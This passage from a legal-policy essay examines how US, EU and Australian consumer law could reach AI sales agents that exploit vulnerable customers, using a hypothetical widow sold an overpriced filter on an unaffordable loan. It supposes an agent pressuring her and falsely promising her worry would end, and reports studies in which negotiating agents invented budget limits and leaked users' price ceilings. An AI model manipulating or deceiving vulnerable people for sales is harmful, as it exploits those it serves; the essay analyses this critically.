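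Each step of the argument used a phrase in the statute. The argument was that borrowers did not understand how long they were likely to stay in debt, that people short of cash had little ability to protect their interests by finding a better option, and that lenders took unreasonable advantage of both problems because repeat borrowing supplied much of their income. The remedy required lenders, for most covered loans, to estimate the borrower's income and major obligations and conclude that she could make the payments and still meet basic living expenses during the loan and for 30 days afterwards.

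The Bureau revoked this part of the rule in July 2020, before lenders had to comply with it. It now thought the research on borrowers' expectations was too weak to support such a large change to the market. It also thought that, legally, borrowers understand enough if they know in general that people can get stuck in these loans, even if they misjudge their own chances.

The CFPB rejected that reasoning in 2023, writing that a borrower who knows that default is possible may still not understand that it is very likely. This seems the better reading of "lack of understanding". A customer can know that some people miss payments without knowing whether she will miss hers, and an arithmetic check is the obvious way to find out. The objection about evidence is harder to dismiss, because the rule would have made many payday loans unlawful and some borrowers use them without getting stuck in debt.

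A separate part of the rule, which survived, restricts repeated attempts to take payments from a borrower's bank account after earlier ones have failed. In its 2026 agenda, the Bureau planned to reconsider that part as well, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

### Whether fixed rules helped borrowers

In 1999 North Carolina became the first state to pass a broad law against predatory mortgages. The law banned early-repayment penalties on smaller home loans, banned repeatedly refinancing loans with no real benefit to the borrower, and required counselling before high-cost loans. In the best-known test of such laws, researchers then compared North Carolina with states that had none.

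Studies of North Carolina's predatory lending law broadly agreed that subprime lending (lending to people with poor credit) fell in the state, but disagreed about whether this was good. Roberto Quercia, Michael Stegman and Walter Davis, at the University of North Carolina, found that the fall was concentrated in refinancing loans with predatory features. They saw no sign that borrowers with poor credit had lost access to loans. Gregory Elliehausen and Michael Staten, using data from a group of large lenders, found that the fall was concentrated among lower-income borrowers, which suggests that the law had cut off some people who wanted to borrow. Keith Harvey and Peter Nigro found that the decline came mainly from fewer applications, and that lenders refused applications about as often as before. Lenders may have stopped pushing loans on people, or they may have stopped offering them.

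The volume of lending can't settle this argument, because it would fall whether the law had stopped bad loans or good ones. Any affordability rule for AI agents would have the same problem. If an operator reports that its agent now sells 10% fewer loans to people over 75, one would have to look at which loans it no longer sells to know whether the rule had worked.

### The widow's loan

The affordability calculation takes one subtraction. She falls short by $66 every month, or nearly $4,000 over the life of the loan.

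A longer loan wouldn't have helped. At 35.9% a year, the first month's interest on $6,000 is about $180, which is already more than she has. If she paid $150 a month, her debt would keep growing. She could just afford to repay $6,000 over 60 months at about 17%, with nothing left for a broken boiler or a dentist. A competent agent that knew her income and costs could work this out in less than a second.

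Two equally precise affordability rules could still give opposite answers about her. Her payment is only about 11% of her income, so a lender that looked only at the ratio of debt payments to income might approve the loan, provided that most of her fixed costs were rent, food and medicine rather than other debts. A lender that looked at what she has left each month would refuse.

Assuming her loan is not secured on her home, none of the federal rules in the table requires either check. The mortgage rules don't cover such a loan, and the Military Lending Act doesn't apply because she is not a service member or a dependant of one. The revoked part of the payday rule would not have helped her either, because it covered loans of up to 45 days and some longer loans with balloon payments.

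Her interest rate of 35.9% is also just below the 36% figure that several rules use. A fee of about $11, deducted from the loan at the start and counted as interest, would push the annual rate past 36%. A regulator might well wonder why the lender chose a rate so close to the limit, but the rate is still below it.

If the finance partner had instead taken a mortgage on her house to secure the filter loan, as door-to-door sellers in California did in the 1970s, the ability-to-repay rule would apply. Unless the benchmark were above 27%, the loan would also count as a high-cost mortgage, and she would have to see a counsellor first. The woman, the price and the chat would be the same, so the fixed rules leave a large gap for loans that aren't secured by a home.

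The ban on abusive practices fills much of this gap. It covers the borrower's loan, and it can reach both lenders and companies that provide services to them. She told the agent that she could not follow paperwork and had nobody to ask, which closely matches the ban's terms "lack of understanding" and "inability". Whether she reasonably relied on the agent depends on what it told her about its role.

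The closest precedent is probably the Bureau's case against American Debt Settlement Solutions, which ended in an agreed judgment in 2013. The company enrolled people and collected fees from them, knowing that their finances made it highly unlikely they could complete its programme. The finance partner would be in much the same position if it knew the widow's income and costs.

The federal ban applies to financial products, so it doesn't cover the price of the water filter. A regulator could use the agent's pressure as evidence about the loan, but the other laws would probably have to address the extra $4,000 charged for the filter.

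### Turning the standards into measurements

Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, made the most direct attempt to express these standards in numbers. They studied discrimination in lending and formalised only the ban on unfair practices, which has a longer history than the ban on abusive ones. They trained between 250 and 464 prediction models on each of three public datasets, which covered incomes, German credit applicants and Boston mortgage applications. They then treated one model as the lender's own and examined which of the others the law might require the lender to use instead.

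To do this, they had to give each legal phrase a number. For "substantial injury", they considered gaps of 10% and 15% between the rates at which men and women were selected. The lender's model on the German data was open to challenge at 10% but not at 15%. For the balance of harms and benefits, they set how much the gap between groups had to shrink to justify each point of lost accuracy. The most lenient version required at least one point, and the strictest required four.

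On the German data, this balancing test could justify giving up 4.5% in accuracy to remove nearly all of the gap. Ordinary discrimination law, as modelled in the paper, tolerated a loss of at most 2%. The paper doesn't claim that its figures are the right ones, but uses them to show which decisions regulators have yet to make. In its results, the same model was lawful or unlawful depending on a threshold that no regulator has set.

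Gillis and colleagues discuss the ban on abusive practices only qualitatively. They suggest that it could cover a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms, because the chatbot may exploit the customer's reliance as well as mislead her. They also doubt that a general warning that the AI can make mistakes would protect the company if the rest of the conversation encouraged the customer to trust the chatbot.

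The Bureau's idea of a windfall may be the easiest part of the abusive standard to measure. A tester could send the agent pairs of invented customers who differ only in whether they mention trouble with paperwork, then compare the loans it offers and how hard it pushes each customer to accept. If the confused customers consistently get worse offers, the operator is gaining from their confusion. But the test would miss an operator that offers everyone the same bad loan and relies on confused customers to accept it, which may be what happened to the widow. It also wouldn't show how large a difference must be to count as unreasonable.

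### States that ban abusive practices outside finance

Every state has a law against deceptive or unfair business practices, but few of these laws mention abusive ones, as Gillis and colleagues point out. New York joined those few when its FAIR Business Practices Act took effect in February 2026. The act added "unfair" and "abusive" practices to a general statute that had covered only deception. It defines "abusive" in nearly the same words as the Dodd-Frank Act, but applies to ordinary goods and services as well as financial ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new provisions.

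Maryland added the word "abusive" to its general consumer protection law in 2018. California also bans abusive practices, but its ban, like the federal one, is aimed at consumer finance. So in California, where the widow lives, the ban applies to her loan but not to the price of her filter. If she lived in New York, the attorney general could challenge the whole sale and argue that the agent took unreasonable advantage of her by quoting $6,000 for a filter that other shops sold for $2,000.

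## Applying the European ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities

If the widow lived in the European Union, an authority could use a ban written specifically for AI, whereas New York's attorney general would have to fit her purchase into wording that Congress wrote for lenders. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

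The ban has applied since February 2025. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has advantages over the older laws, because an authority can act before anyone has bought anything, and can act against the developer as well as the operator. But it protects fewer people than most of those laws do, and its main terms are about as vague as theirs.

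The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the best guide to those terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

### Which vulnerabilities count

The Commission takes "vulnerabilities" to include cognitive, emotional and physical weaknesses, but the weakness must result from one of the three listed grounds.

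Age covers both children and older people. An older person may qualify because of reduced cognitive capacity, even without dementia. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, stops someone from taking part in society equally. One of the Commission's examples is a mental health chatbot that takes advantage of its users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

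The social or economic ground is harder to define. It covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission would also include some temporary situations, such as unemployment or over-indebtedness. An algorithm could break the ban by advertising predatory financial products to desperate people in low-income postcodes. Choosing customers by their brand of phone would not break it, because the brand is too weak a sign that someone belongs to a vulnerable group.

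In the Commission's view, "grievances or loneliness" don't count as vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience them. "Grievances" may be a mistake for "grief", but grief would be excluded for the same reason. So the ban doesn't protect a well-off man of 45 who tells an agent that his wife died last week, even if the agent uses her death to sell him something. If he were 85 and easily confused, his grief could matter because it made his confusion easier to exploit. The Commission makes a similar point about older people's isolation.

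This distinction seems strange, since a recent bereavement probably affects most people's judgment more than turning seventy does. The American ban on abusive practices has no such list of grounds. The younger widower might be able to use Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is. But an authority would have to identify such a technique and show that it appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) requires neither, because the Commission assumes that people in the listed groups already have more trouble making such decisions.

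### Exploitation that nobody intended

Under the ban, distorting behaviour can be either the system's "objective" or its "effect", so nobody has to intend it. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training rewards them. Sales training like Javo's could teach an agent such techniques even if nobody instructed it to manipulate.

The ban applies only if the system's effect is substantial and leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. An authority normally considers the average member of the group that the system targets. The Commission accepts that this may not work for highly personalised messages, and allows an authority to consider the individual instead. Authorities could easily end up doing this in most cases involving AI sales agents.

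An authority must still show that the system "exploits" a vulnerability, which the Commission defines as "objectively making use" of it in a harmful way. An app that blind people can't use does not exploit their blindness. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data does not automatically exploit their poverty either. But the Commission would count it as exploitation if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to harm them significantly, and does nothing to correct it.

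By the same reasoning, an agent that offers every customer the same overpriced filter might not break the ban at first, even if confused customers accept the offer most often. That could change if the retailer notices this pattern and leaves the agent unchanged. So although the Act does not require intent, what the retailer knew may still decide some cases.

### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, mainly to explain Article 5(1)(a). A system that persuades lawfully can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate that information. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. In one Commission example, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are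 most likely to buy.

A sales agent could do much the same with an anxious customer, and it wouldn't need to infer her anxiety if she had told it how she felt. Its hidden sales goal would also count against it. But the Act's preamble accepts that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves, and I doubt a court would treat a hidden goal as enough on its own.

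The Future of Privacy Forum's commentary *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that both bans set a high threshold and contain "some highly subjective elements". It adds that complying with other laws, such as data protection law, can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

A company may use information about a customer's vulnerability to help her. The Commission gives the example of a bank whose system complies with other applicable laws and uses clients' age or financial situation to protect and support those who are vulnerable. An agent could therefore detect that a customer is confused and slow the sale down.

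### How small losses add up

The Commission sets no numerical threshold for "significant harm". Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. A loss that most people could absorb may be significant for an older or disabled person. One example is a system that targets older people with expensive medical treatments, unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments, which reduces their savings, increases their debt and causes emotional distress.

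One criticism is that this test could miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a companion app talks every evening to a man with an intellectual disability and persuades him to buy a €30 extra each week. After two years he has spent €3,120, but an authority that examined each purchase separately might never find significant harm.

The Commission says authorities should consider cumulative effects. It recognises that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first, and that brief effects may count if they happen often. It also doesn't matter when the harm appears, as long as it is reasonably likely. This approach works fairly well for the man with the companion app, because one company received all the money and should have a record of every purchase.

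The ban works less well if the agents of ten different shops each sell something to the same vulnerable person, because no single company caused the total loss. It is also hard to apply when a loss is spread over many people. If an agent overcharged a million older customers by €20 each, it would take €20 million from them. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be "material and significant", which €20 usually isn't.

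A developer can't always tell from a product's design whether it is banned. According to the Commission, a companion app may break the rules on manipulation if it makes its users emotionally dependent in a way that could seriously harm them. An app that imitates human emotion to keep users engaged is outside the ban if it doesn't otherwise manipulate them and is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A developer may have to follow users for months to find out whether its app has these effects.

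### The consumer law for milder cases

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law from 2005, does not require significant harm. It prohibits unfair, misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if a business presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

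Authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that when a practice targets particularly vulnerable people, authorities can judge it from those people's perspective instead. The directive describes such people by their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".

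Suppose a retailer's AI agent confuses an 80-year-old woman into paying €300 for a filter that costs €100 elsewhere. Losing €200 would probably not be significant harm under the AI Act unless she was very poor. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could still apply, and the retailer couldn't defend itself just by showing that an average shopper would have understood the offer.

The directive is also more likely than Article 5(1)(b) to protect the 45-year-old widower. Its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include grief, but its separate rules on aggressive practices take account of a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment.

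### The widow's sale in Europe

Suppose the widow lived in the EU and the figures were in euros. Her age and reduced cognitive capacity put her within the first ground, and her impairment probably counts as a disability if it is long-term. Her income is tight, but she is hardly in extreme poverty. The loan may leave her over-indebted, but that would result from the sale, so it is not a vulnerability the agent exploited.

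The retailer's best argument is that the agent played on her anxiety and isolation, neither of which the ban lists. This argument has some force if the agent told her the filter would put her mind at rest. It is much weaker if the agent also hurried her through a 60-month loan agreement after she said she couldn't follow paperwork, because that difficulty probably comes from her impairment.

The harm is easier to establish. On the same loan terms, a €2,000 filter would have cost her about €4,330 in total, so she pays about €8,650 more than she needed to. She is also short by €66 a month for five years. An authority would very likely consider this harm significant for an 81-year-old on €1,900 a month.

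If the agent pressed her to buy, I think she has a good case under Article 5(1)(b), even on a narrow reading. If it only quoted the price and answered her questions, her case is weak unless the retailer already knew that the agent was selling unaffordable filters to confused people. Either way, an authority might prefer to use the directive because it would have less to prove. But the AI Act would let the authority act against the agent itself, and possibly its developer. The Commission expects developers to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to forbid prohibited uses in their terms.

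### Enforcement and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. Nearly two years after it took effect, no authority appears to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(b). Recent enforcement of the AI Act has focused on other matters. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission gained powers in August 2026 to evaluate AI models and restrict their access to the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the EU's AI rules concerns incidents at AI laboratories.

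Lawmakers have also written more precise bans. On 2 December 2026, bans took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) doesn't require an authority to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm. Exploitative selling would be much harder to define this concretely, because a message that is harmless to one customer can seriously harm another.

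The consumer rules may change sooner than the AI Act's ban on exploitation. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. The new vulnerability test would include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) read this as accepting that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, and that vulnerability is not a matter of categories such as age or disability.

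The 45-year-old widower could well meet the new test. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, includes loneliness among the conditions that can change how people respond to commercial pressure. But someone who is only lonely might struggle to show that their loneliness was grave enough to impair their judgment.

Some of the proposal's other rules would be easier to check. It would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to manipulate consumers, and would ban ten deceptive design practices outright. One is repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions, which a reviewer could look for in a chat log. However, it isn't clear that the rule would cover an agent's replies as well as its buttons and menus.

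The proposed limit on personalised pricing is narrower. It would apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable or a minor, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. It wouldn't help the widow if the retailer charged everyone €6,000. The Commission also considered a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal leaves it out.

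The proposal deals with slow harm more directly than the AI Act does. It would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so an authority could challenge an app's influence even if the user bought nothing. It also recognises that some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use. But its main remedy is an off switch, which Domínguez de Olazábal criticises for leaving users to protect themselves. A person who has become dependent on a companion app may be the least likely to use the switch.

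The proposal's rules on AI agents concern agents that act on people's behalf, so they don't seem to cover a shop's own sales agent. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopt it as it stands, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread breaches.

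## Deciding what an AI agent and its operator knew

The European ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm, but many of the other laws depend on what the seller knew or intended. Suppose no employee read the widow's conversation with the agent. The retailer would say it knew nothing about her, and a court would have to decide whether what she told the agent counts as something the retailer knew.

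### How much each test requires

| What the claimant must prove | Where the requirement appears | The widow's position |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge or purpose | "Intent to defraud" under California's elder abuse law; the "predatory state of mind" in *Kakavas*; the proposed EU limit on personalised pricing | Difficult if nobody read the chat |
| Constructive knowledge | California's "should have known" test for wrongful use; *Amadio*, on its broader reading | Easier, since a shop that sells by chat should know what customers say there |
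| Effect or conduct alone | Ability-to-repay rules; interference with a borrower's understanding under the US ban on abusive practices; usually the EU's Article 5(1)(b) | No proof of knowledge needed |

American courts judging unconscionability treat the seller's knowledge as useful evidence but don't require it, so the hardest cases are those in the first row. Lawyers have proposed several ways to prove knowledge or purpose when software conducted the conversation.

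### Treating the agent's acts as the operator's

American statutes on electronic transactions already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed them at the time. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, applies the same reasoning to how an agent behaves. A business that gives a human agent a broad task, such as negotiating the best available terms, generally bears the risk of how the agent carries it out. Gervais and Nay think a business using an AI agent should bear that risk too.

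They tested what such an agent might do by having two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. If the retailer's agent had invented a fact to close the widow's sale, the retailer could not defend itself by showing that it never told the agent to lie.

This approach deals better with what an agent did than with what it knew. Courts can attribute a human agent's knowledge to a company, but it is less clear that an AI agent has any knowledge to attribute. Diamantis warns in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that the law has always defined corporate misconduct through the misconduct of employees, so companies could become increasingly immune as software replaces their employees. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that English rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention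 and agency, which creates a similar difficulty.

The gap is probably narrower in the widow's case, because she used a channel the retailer had set up for customers' messages. If she had sent a letter, the retailer could hardly defend itself by saying it never opened it. But a rule that treats a company as knowing everything its customers type would be harsh on a retailer with a million conversations a year, some of them ambiguous.

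### Ascribing intent to the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, try to avoid the question of what a machine knows. They want courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, they would have courts ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

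They argue that some laws require proof of a person's actual state of mind because a looser rule might frighten people out of lawful behaviour, especially speech, but that a program has no such liberty to protect. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

If an agent sends a 60-month loan agreement to a customer who can't follow paperwork, it is foreseeable that she will sign without understanding it. A court could presume that the agent intended that result. It could also ask whether a reasonable retailer would have tested the agent with customers like her before launching it.

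Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal only for defamation and copyright. Exploitation is harder, because it is always foreseeable that some customers will buy unwisely. Their standard could also go beyond preventing a lighter duty and impose a heavier one. The casino in *Kakavas* was not liable for being indifferent to a gambler's interests, but a reasonableness standard might make an operator that used an AI agent liable for the same indifference. The number of people an agent can reach may justify this heavier duty. But a retailer's managers do have a liberty to trade, and an unclear standard could discourage them from selling to older people at all.

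### Inferring intent from how the agent behaves

Gervais and Nay stay closer to the traditional question. They point out that courts have never been able to observe intent directly. Judges infer it from what people do, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional:

- how far the agent chose its own strategy
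- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, particularly for vulnerable people

Whether conduct counts as intentional could depend on the area of law, so a court might find intent in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial over the same conduct.

Gervais and Nay tested persistence by giving an agent a programming task and sabotaging the task in various ways over 50 trials. The agent usually changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. A chat log could show similar persistence if the widow hesitated three times and the agent tried a new argument each time.

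This approach is weak because persistence shows only that the agent was trying to sell her a filter, which nobody disputes. She needs to show that it was using her vulnerability to do so. A change in the agent's arguments after she mentioned her anxiety would be better evidence. Behavior that is hard to explain is also an odd sign of intent, since people do many inexplicable things by accident. It would make more sense to count the difficulty against an operator that cannot explain its own product, a rule of evidence that Gervais and Nay also suggest.

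### Reading intent from the company's systems

Under law professor Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", a company shows its state of mind through its systems, policies and practices. She developed the theory in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* as an alternative to approaches that look for the state of mind of particular individuals, and applies it to groups of companies in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025). If a company sells through an AI agent, the evidence of its state of mind could include the system prompt, test results and the decision to launch, even if no such individual can be found.

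The closest case is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college sold online courses, at times for between $13,000 and $20,000. The government paid the fees, and each student then owed the government that amount plus 20%. The college paid outside recruiters on commission and never met its students in person. Its managers knew that recruiters might mislead people or enrol people who could not do the courses.

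Two safeguards reduced these risks. About 48 hours after someone applied, when the recruiter would not be present, a college employee phoned to check that the applicant understood the debt and was able to study. The college also withdrew students who had never taken part online and could not be reached, and did so before they owed anything.

In 2015 enrolments fell, and recruiters complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult". The college removed both safeguards that September. It then claimed about $54 million for unwitting or unsuitable students, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery.

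The court rejected the college's argument that it had not acted unconscionably because it had not intended these risks to materialise. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that the court did not need evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. Blake Wills, an executive of the parent company, was also liable because he knew the facts that made up the conduct, whether or not he realised that a court would call it unconscionable.

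The High Court's support for Bant's theory may be narrower than she suggests when she writes that the court has endorsed and applied it. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), she highlights the separate judgments of Justices Gordon and Edelman for their discussion of corporate knowledge and intention. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot could rely on an unchallenged finding that senior people knew about both risks. The case therefore leaves some doubt about how the court would treat a harmful system that no manager understood.

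Suppose the retailer's agent had originally offered a call from a human whenever a customer said she could not follow paperwork, and the retailer removed this step because it was losing sales. The widow's case would then closely resemble the students'. Her case would be weaker if the retailer had never had such a step, which could reward operators for never adding safeguards. But removing a safeguard hurts the company's defence largely because it is evidence that the company understood the risk, and complaints or test results can be evidence of that too.

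A better objection is that the agent's tactics may come from training that the retailer neither chose nor saw. Calling such a tactic the retailer's intention is artificial on the agent's first day, but much more reasonable once the retailer has seen the tactic and kept using the agent.

### Looking to the programmer

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered what a programmer had known. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program made sales at 250 times market value. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had taken advantage of this.

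The majority asked whether, between writing the program and the trades, the programmer had expected that only someone making a mistake would accept such prices, and had meant to profit from the mistake. He had not, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's question applies surprisingly well to the price of the filter. If the person who set the price at $6,000 expected that only customers who misunderstood the market would pay it, that expectation could count against the retailer, even though nobody there had heard of the widow.

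Asking what the programmer knew works badly for statements made by an AI agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that each step of such a program reflects a decision by the programmer. A language model can answer the same message in different ways, and no programmer chooses the particular sentence that frightens a widow. Cheong and Zou consider the law of mistake inadequate for such systems and prefer statutory unconscionability.

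The choice between these approaches matters most if the retailer launched its agent in good faith and the agent's conversation with the widow was the first to go wrong. Treating the agent's acts as the retailer's would help her, and ascribed intent might too. Bant's approach and the test in *Quoine* probably would not, because neither the retailer's systems nor its programmers had yet shown any sign of exploitation.

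### The operator's dilemma

A cautious operator might build its agent to detect vulnerable customers. Suppose a program labels the widow "confused" and "isolated" after her first message. The retailer now has a record of what it might otherwise deny knowing. Such labels also give it a list of the customers who may be easiest to persuade. If the agent keeps selling to the widow as before, her label could be the most damaging evidence against the retailer.

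The operator could instead build an agent that ignores signs of vulnerability, but that would resemble the lenders' arrangement in *Stubbings*. Gervais and Nay explain that the law can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. They add that a court may infer that a company was aware of the danger if it could have tested an agent in a high-risk setting but declined to. They are discussing criminal law, but a civil court could reason similarly.

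Under the Model Penal Code, however, an influential template for American criminal statutes, failing to look is wilful blindness only if the person is aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists. A shop selling $20 phone cases has little reason to expect that its agent will financially ruin a confused customer, but a retailer selling $6,000 filters on credit has much more.

Detecting vulnerability is usually the safer choice, provided the operator uses it only to protect people. The operator could use the label to stop the agent from urging a purchase or to bring in a human, and keep it out of marketing and sales training. The detector could still flag capable people or miss the widow, and the operator would have to deal with those mistakes.

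Privacy law complicates both options. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a business generally needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process information about someone's health. A label suggesting cognitive impairment would probably count as health information. A retailer might therefore need a confused customer's consent to assess her confusion, but that confusion would cast doubt on her consent.

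The GDPR also requires businesses to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. An operator that deletes customers' remarks could therefore cite this duty, whatever its real reason. California's privacy law is less strict, but it lets people limit how covered businesses use sensitive information, including health information.

Part of the answer may be for the agent to respond to the remark without diagnosing the person. When the widow types that she can't follow the paperwork, the agent can explain the total cost again and stop pressing her, without adding a label to her profile. The log could record that the agent paused the sale but not why. This raises fewer privacy problems than a permanent label, though it would leave the retailer with less evidence that it treated her well.

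### Dividing responsibility between developer and operator

Suppose the retailer's only instruction to the agent was to recommend the $6,000 filter and help hesitant customers decide. A shop manager could lawfully give human staff the same instruction. The agent then told the widow that her worry would stop as soon as she signed. That tactic came from the model in pursuit of the retailer's goal, as in Jiang and colleagues' airline example.

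Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility between developers and operators according to what each controls. Developers shape an agent's behaviour through its training and objectives, while operators decide where to use it, who can reach it and what safeguards to add. Ayres and Balkin make a similar argument about defamation. They say designers should choose training material carefully, test for risks, anticipate misuse, install filters and fix new problems as they appear. They add that a warning does not excuse careless design.

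American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so they rarely applied the strict liability that covers defective products. Gervais and Nay think this is changing. They point to a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. At that early stage, the judge allowed claims about the chatbot's design to go ahead but did not decide whether the company was liable.

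The widow's most obvious defendant is the retailer, which was paid for the sale, could read the conversations and could have tested the agent on confused customers. The developer's share of the liability should grow with its contribution to the tactic. Its defence would be weak if it had trained the model to maximise sales, or if it had seen in its own tests that ordinary sales instructions led the model to exploit people and had told nobody. Its defence would be much stronger if it had built in a safeguard that the retailer switched off.

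Australian law could also make a developer liable, like Wills, for taking part in the retailer's conduct if the developer knew the essential facts. Merely supplying a general-purpose model would rarely give it that knowledge.

### When the customer has an AI agent too

Suppose the widow asks her AI assistant to buy a filter, and it bargains with the retailer's agent. The assistant isn't anxious and can read a loan agreement in seconds. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that people often want someone less desperate for a deal than they are to bargain for them.

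But if the retailer is responsible for its agent, it will argue that the widow is responsible for hers, so she can't claim that she didn't understand the loan when her assistant did. Her own vulnerability should still count, because she has to repay the debt and may be unable to instruct the assistant properly or check its work. A good assistant might weaken her claim, as independent advice can, but one that never asked what she could afford would help the retailer about as little as the advisers' certificates did in *Stubbings*.

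The assistant may also reveal more about her than she realises. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent in 720 simulated conversations. In half of them, the buyer's agent had a description of a customer but no budget. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular maximum price between $50 and $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated that maximum.

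On average, its estimate rose by $1.00 for each $1 increase in the intended maximum. When the buyer's agent instead had a budget in dollars and an instruction to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents. Removing details such as the customer's occupation and lifestyle from the conversations hardly helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents, because the agent's questions were enough to reveal roughly how much the customer would pay.

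Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling the assistant to be discreet will not solve the problem. They did not test whether an assistant would leak a user's vulnerability in the same way, but it plausibly could. An assistant that knows the widow is frightened about her water might keep asking about safety and never about price. The retailer's agent could then exploit her fear even though she never wrote to it.

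The quality of the assistant also matters. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), nine models bargained over real products in simulated sales. When the weakest model was selling, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but when it was buying, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. Some buyers' agents also exceeded their budgets. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a retailer could still afford a better agent than many of its customers can.

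People may not notice that they have a weaker agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. In the trials that mixed two models, buyers with the weaker model paid an average of $24.18 when the seller had the stronger one, compared with $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model. Yet people rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically. The participants were colleagues trading cheap items, and no company was trying to profit from them, but the experiment suggests that a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that she got a fair deal.

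Having a weak assistant is not usually a vulnerability under these laws. The widow would have a better argument if she depended on the assistant because of her impairment and the retailer's agent exploited the assistant's mistakes. If a weak assistant were enough on its own, the law would have to protect everyone who uses a cheaper model, which would greatly broaden the meaning of "special disadvantage".

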